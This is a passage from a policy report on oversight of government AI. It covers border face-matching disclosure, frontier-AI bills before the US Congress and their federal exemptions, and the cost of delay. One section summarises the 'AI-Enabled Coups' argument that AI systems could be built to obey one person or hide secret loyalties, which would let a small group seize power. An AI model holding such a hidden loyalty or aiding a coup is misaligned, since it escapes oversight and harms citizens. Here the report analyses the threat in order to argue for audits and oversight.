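| The system | Purpose, vendor, legal basis and the airports or crossings that use it | Exact camera positions and the match threshold |
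| The watchlist | Who can add a name, and on what grounds | The names |
| Accuracy | Rates of false alerts, overall and by sex, age and ethnic group | Disguises or lighting that defeat the tool |
| Use | Yearly numbers of alerts, detentions and confirmed errors | The log of each search and the officer who made it |
| Waivers | The duty waived and the expiry date | Operational reasons, which the overseer and a legislative committee can read |
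| Mistakes | How to complain, and the number of complaints upheld | Details that would identify a traveller or an investigation |

An officer could reject a match and let the traveller through, and a manager at the agency could pause the tool. If neither acted, the overseer could stop the tool or limit its use.

For example, a software update might raise the error rate to one in 2,000, or 50 wrong alerts a day. The agency would have to report this to the overseer, who could order it to restore the old version. If that were impossible, the overseer could forbid detention until two officers had separately compared the faces, or suspend the tool. The agency could appeal to a judge cleared to see the evidence, but the order would stay in force unless the judge lifted it.

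During an imminent threat, the agency could keep the tool running for 48 hours while it asked for permission. At other times, suspending the tool would mean going back to checking passports by hand, which would lengthen queues and perhaps let a suspect through. The overseer would have to weigh those drawbacks against the harm to people the tool was wrongly stopping.

These numbers are invented. A real agency might find that publishing error rates by group helps smugglers choose couriers. The overseer could then agree to seal those rates for a year, but the agency would still have to measure them.

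### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that members of the US Congress have put forward on the most powerful AI models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None seems designed to bind federal agencies that build or use AI.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July, would require only "large" developers to publish a safety framework and have it audited. To count as large, a developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. As under California's SB 53, a federal laboratory would be unlikely to meet the revenue test, though a contractor that runs one might.

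Like SB 53, the July text excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, but the exclusion probably keeps this emergency power from covering risks created by lawful federal uses.

Under the licensing rules in the bill's July text, the outside organisations that assess the very largest developers would have to show independence from the AI industry but not from government, although the government is an important customer of those developers. Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, has since revised the bill.

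Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. An agency that trained a model for its own staff would not be releasing it, so such a rule would not apply unless it also covered internal use. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. Evaluators could check a commercial model before an agency bought it, but their checks wouldn't show how the agency used it.

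US courts usually presume that a general word such as "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. If Congress wants agencies to follow AI safety rules, it should therefore say so explicitly, as it did in 1992 when it made them subject to hazardous waste fines. For now, companies face more outside scrutiny than agencies do. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. OMB, by contrast, lets an agency's own staff review its high-impact AI.

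### Could exempt state AI concentrate power?

Leaders who want to seize or keep power illegally have always needed help from soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom might refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because a small group may need far fewer people to cooperate if AI systems do the work.

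"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) describes three dangers. A head of state could have AI systems built to obey one person instead of the law. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in a system that appears to serve everyone. A few people could also get exclusive access to AI capabilities, such as hacking or military planning, that give them a decisive advantage. The paper recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that experts audit them for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to powerful capabilities.

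Exemptions could make each danger harder to notice. Without outside testing, nobody independent checks whether a military AI system would follow an illegal order, and legislators may not know the system exists if a register leaves it out. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner gives a hypothetical example involving early access. He argues that, under a secret framework, the administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic rival. He accepts that the June action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to require disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a power to override such decisions.

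The coup argument concerns systems far more capable and independent than a face-matching tool, so it is little help in deciding how to regulate a benefits office. It also applies to companies, whose executives could build secret loyalties into their systems. Strict duties for the state and weak ones for firms could shift power to the firms. An overseer whom the president can dismiss would be little protection against the president. Still, a system can be accurate and secure and yet obey the wrong person, so the argument is a reason to oversee military and police AI closely even if those agencies have a good safety record.

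### What oversight could delay

Heavier duties could leave a government using worse tools than its opponents. AI is quickly getting better at hacking, and a defender who waits three months for approval may be protecting a network with an outdated model. In a small example from June's export-control dispute, an order meant to prevent harm led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5. Parts of the NSA, which helps defend military networks, also lost access, according to Defense One.

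A county with two IT staff can't write a long assessment for every piece of software, and might give up on a translation tool that would help people apply for benefits. A central laboratory could test common products once for every agency, so that each office only has to check how it uses them. Legislators could also apply the full set of duties only to systems that can lead to detention, loss of income or physical harm.

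Military AI is the hardest to oversee because delay and error can both kill. If commanders act first and face review later, reviewers may not find a fault until it has killed someone.
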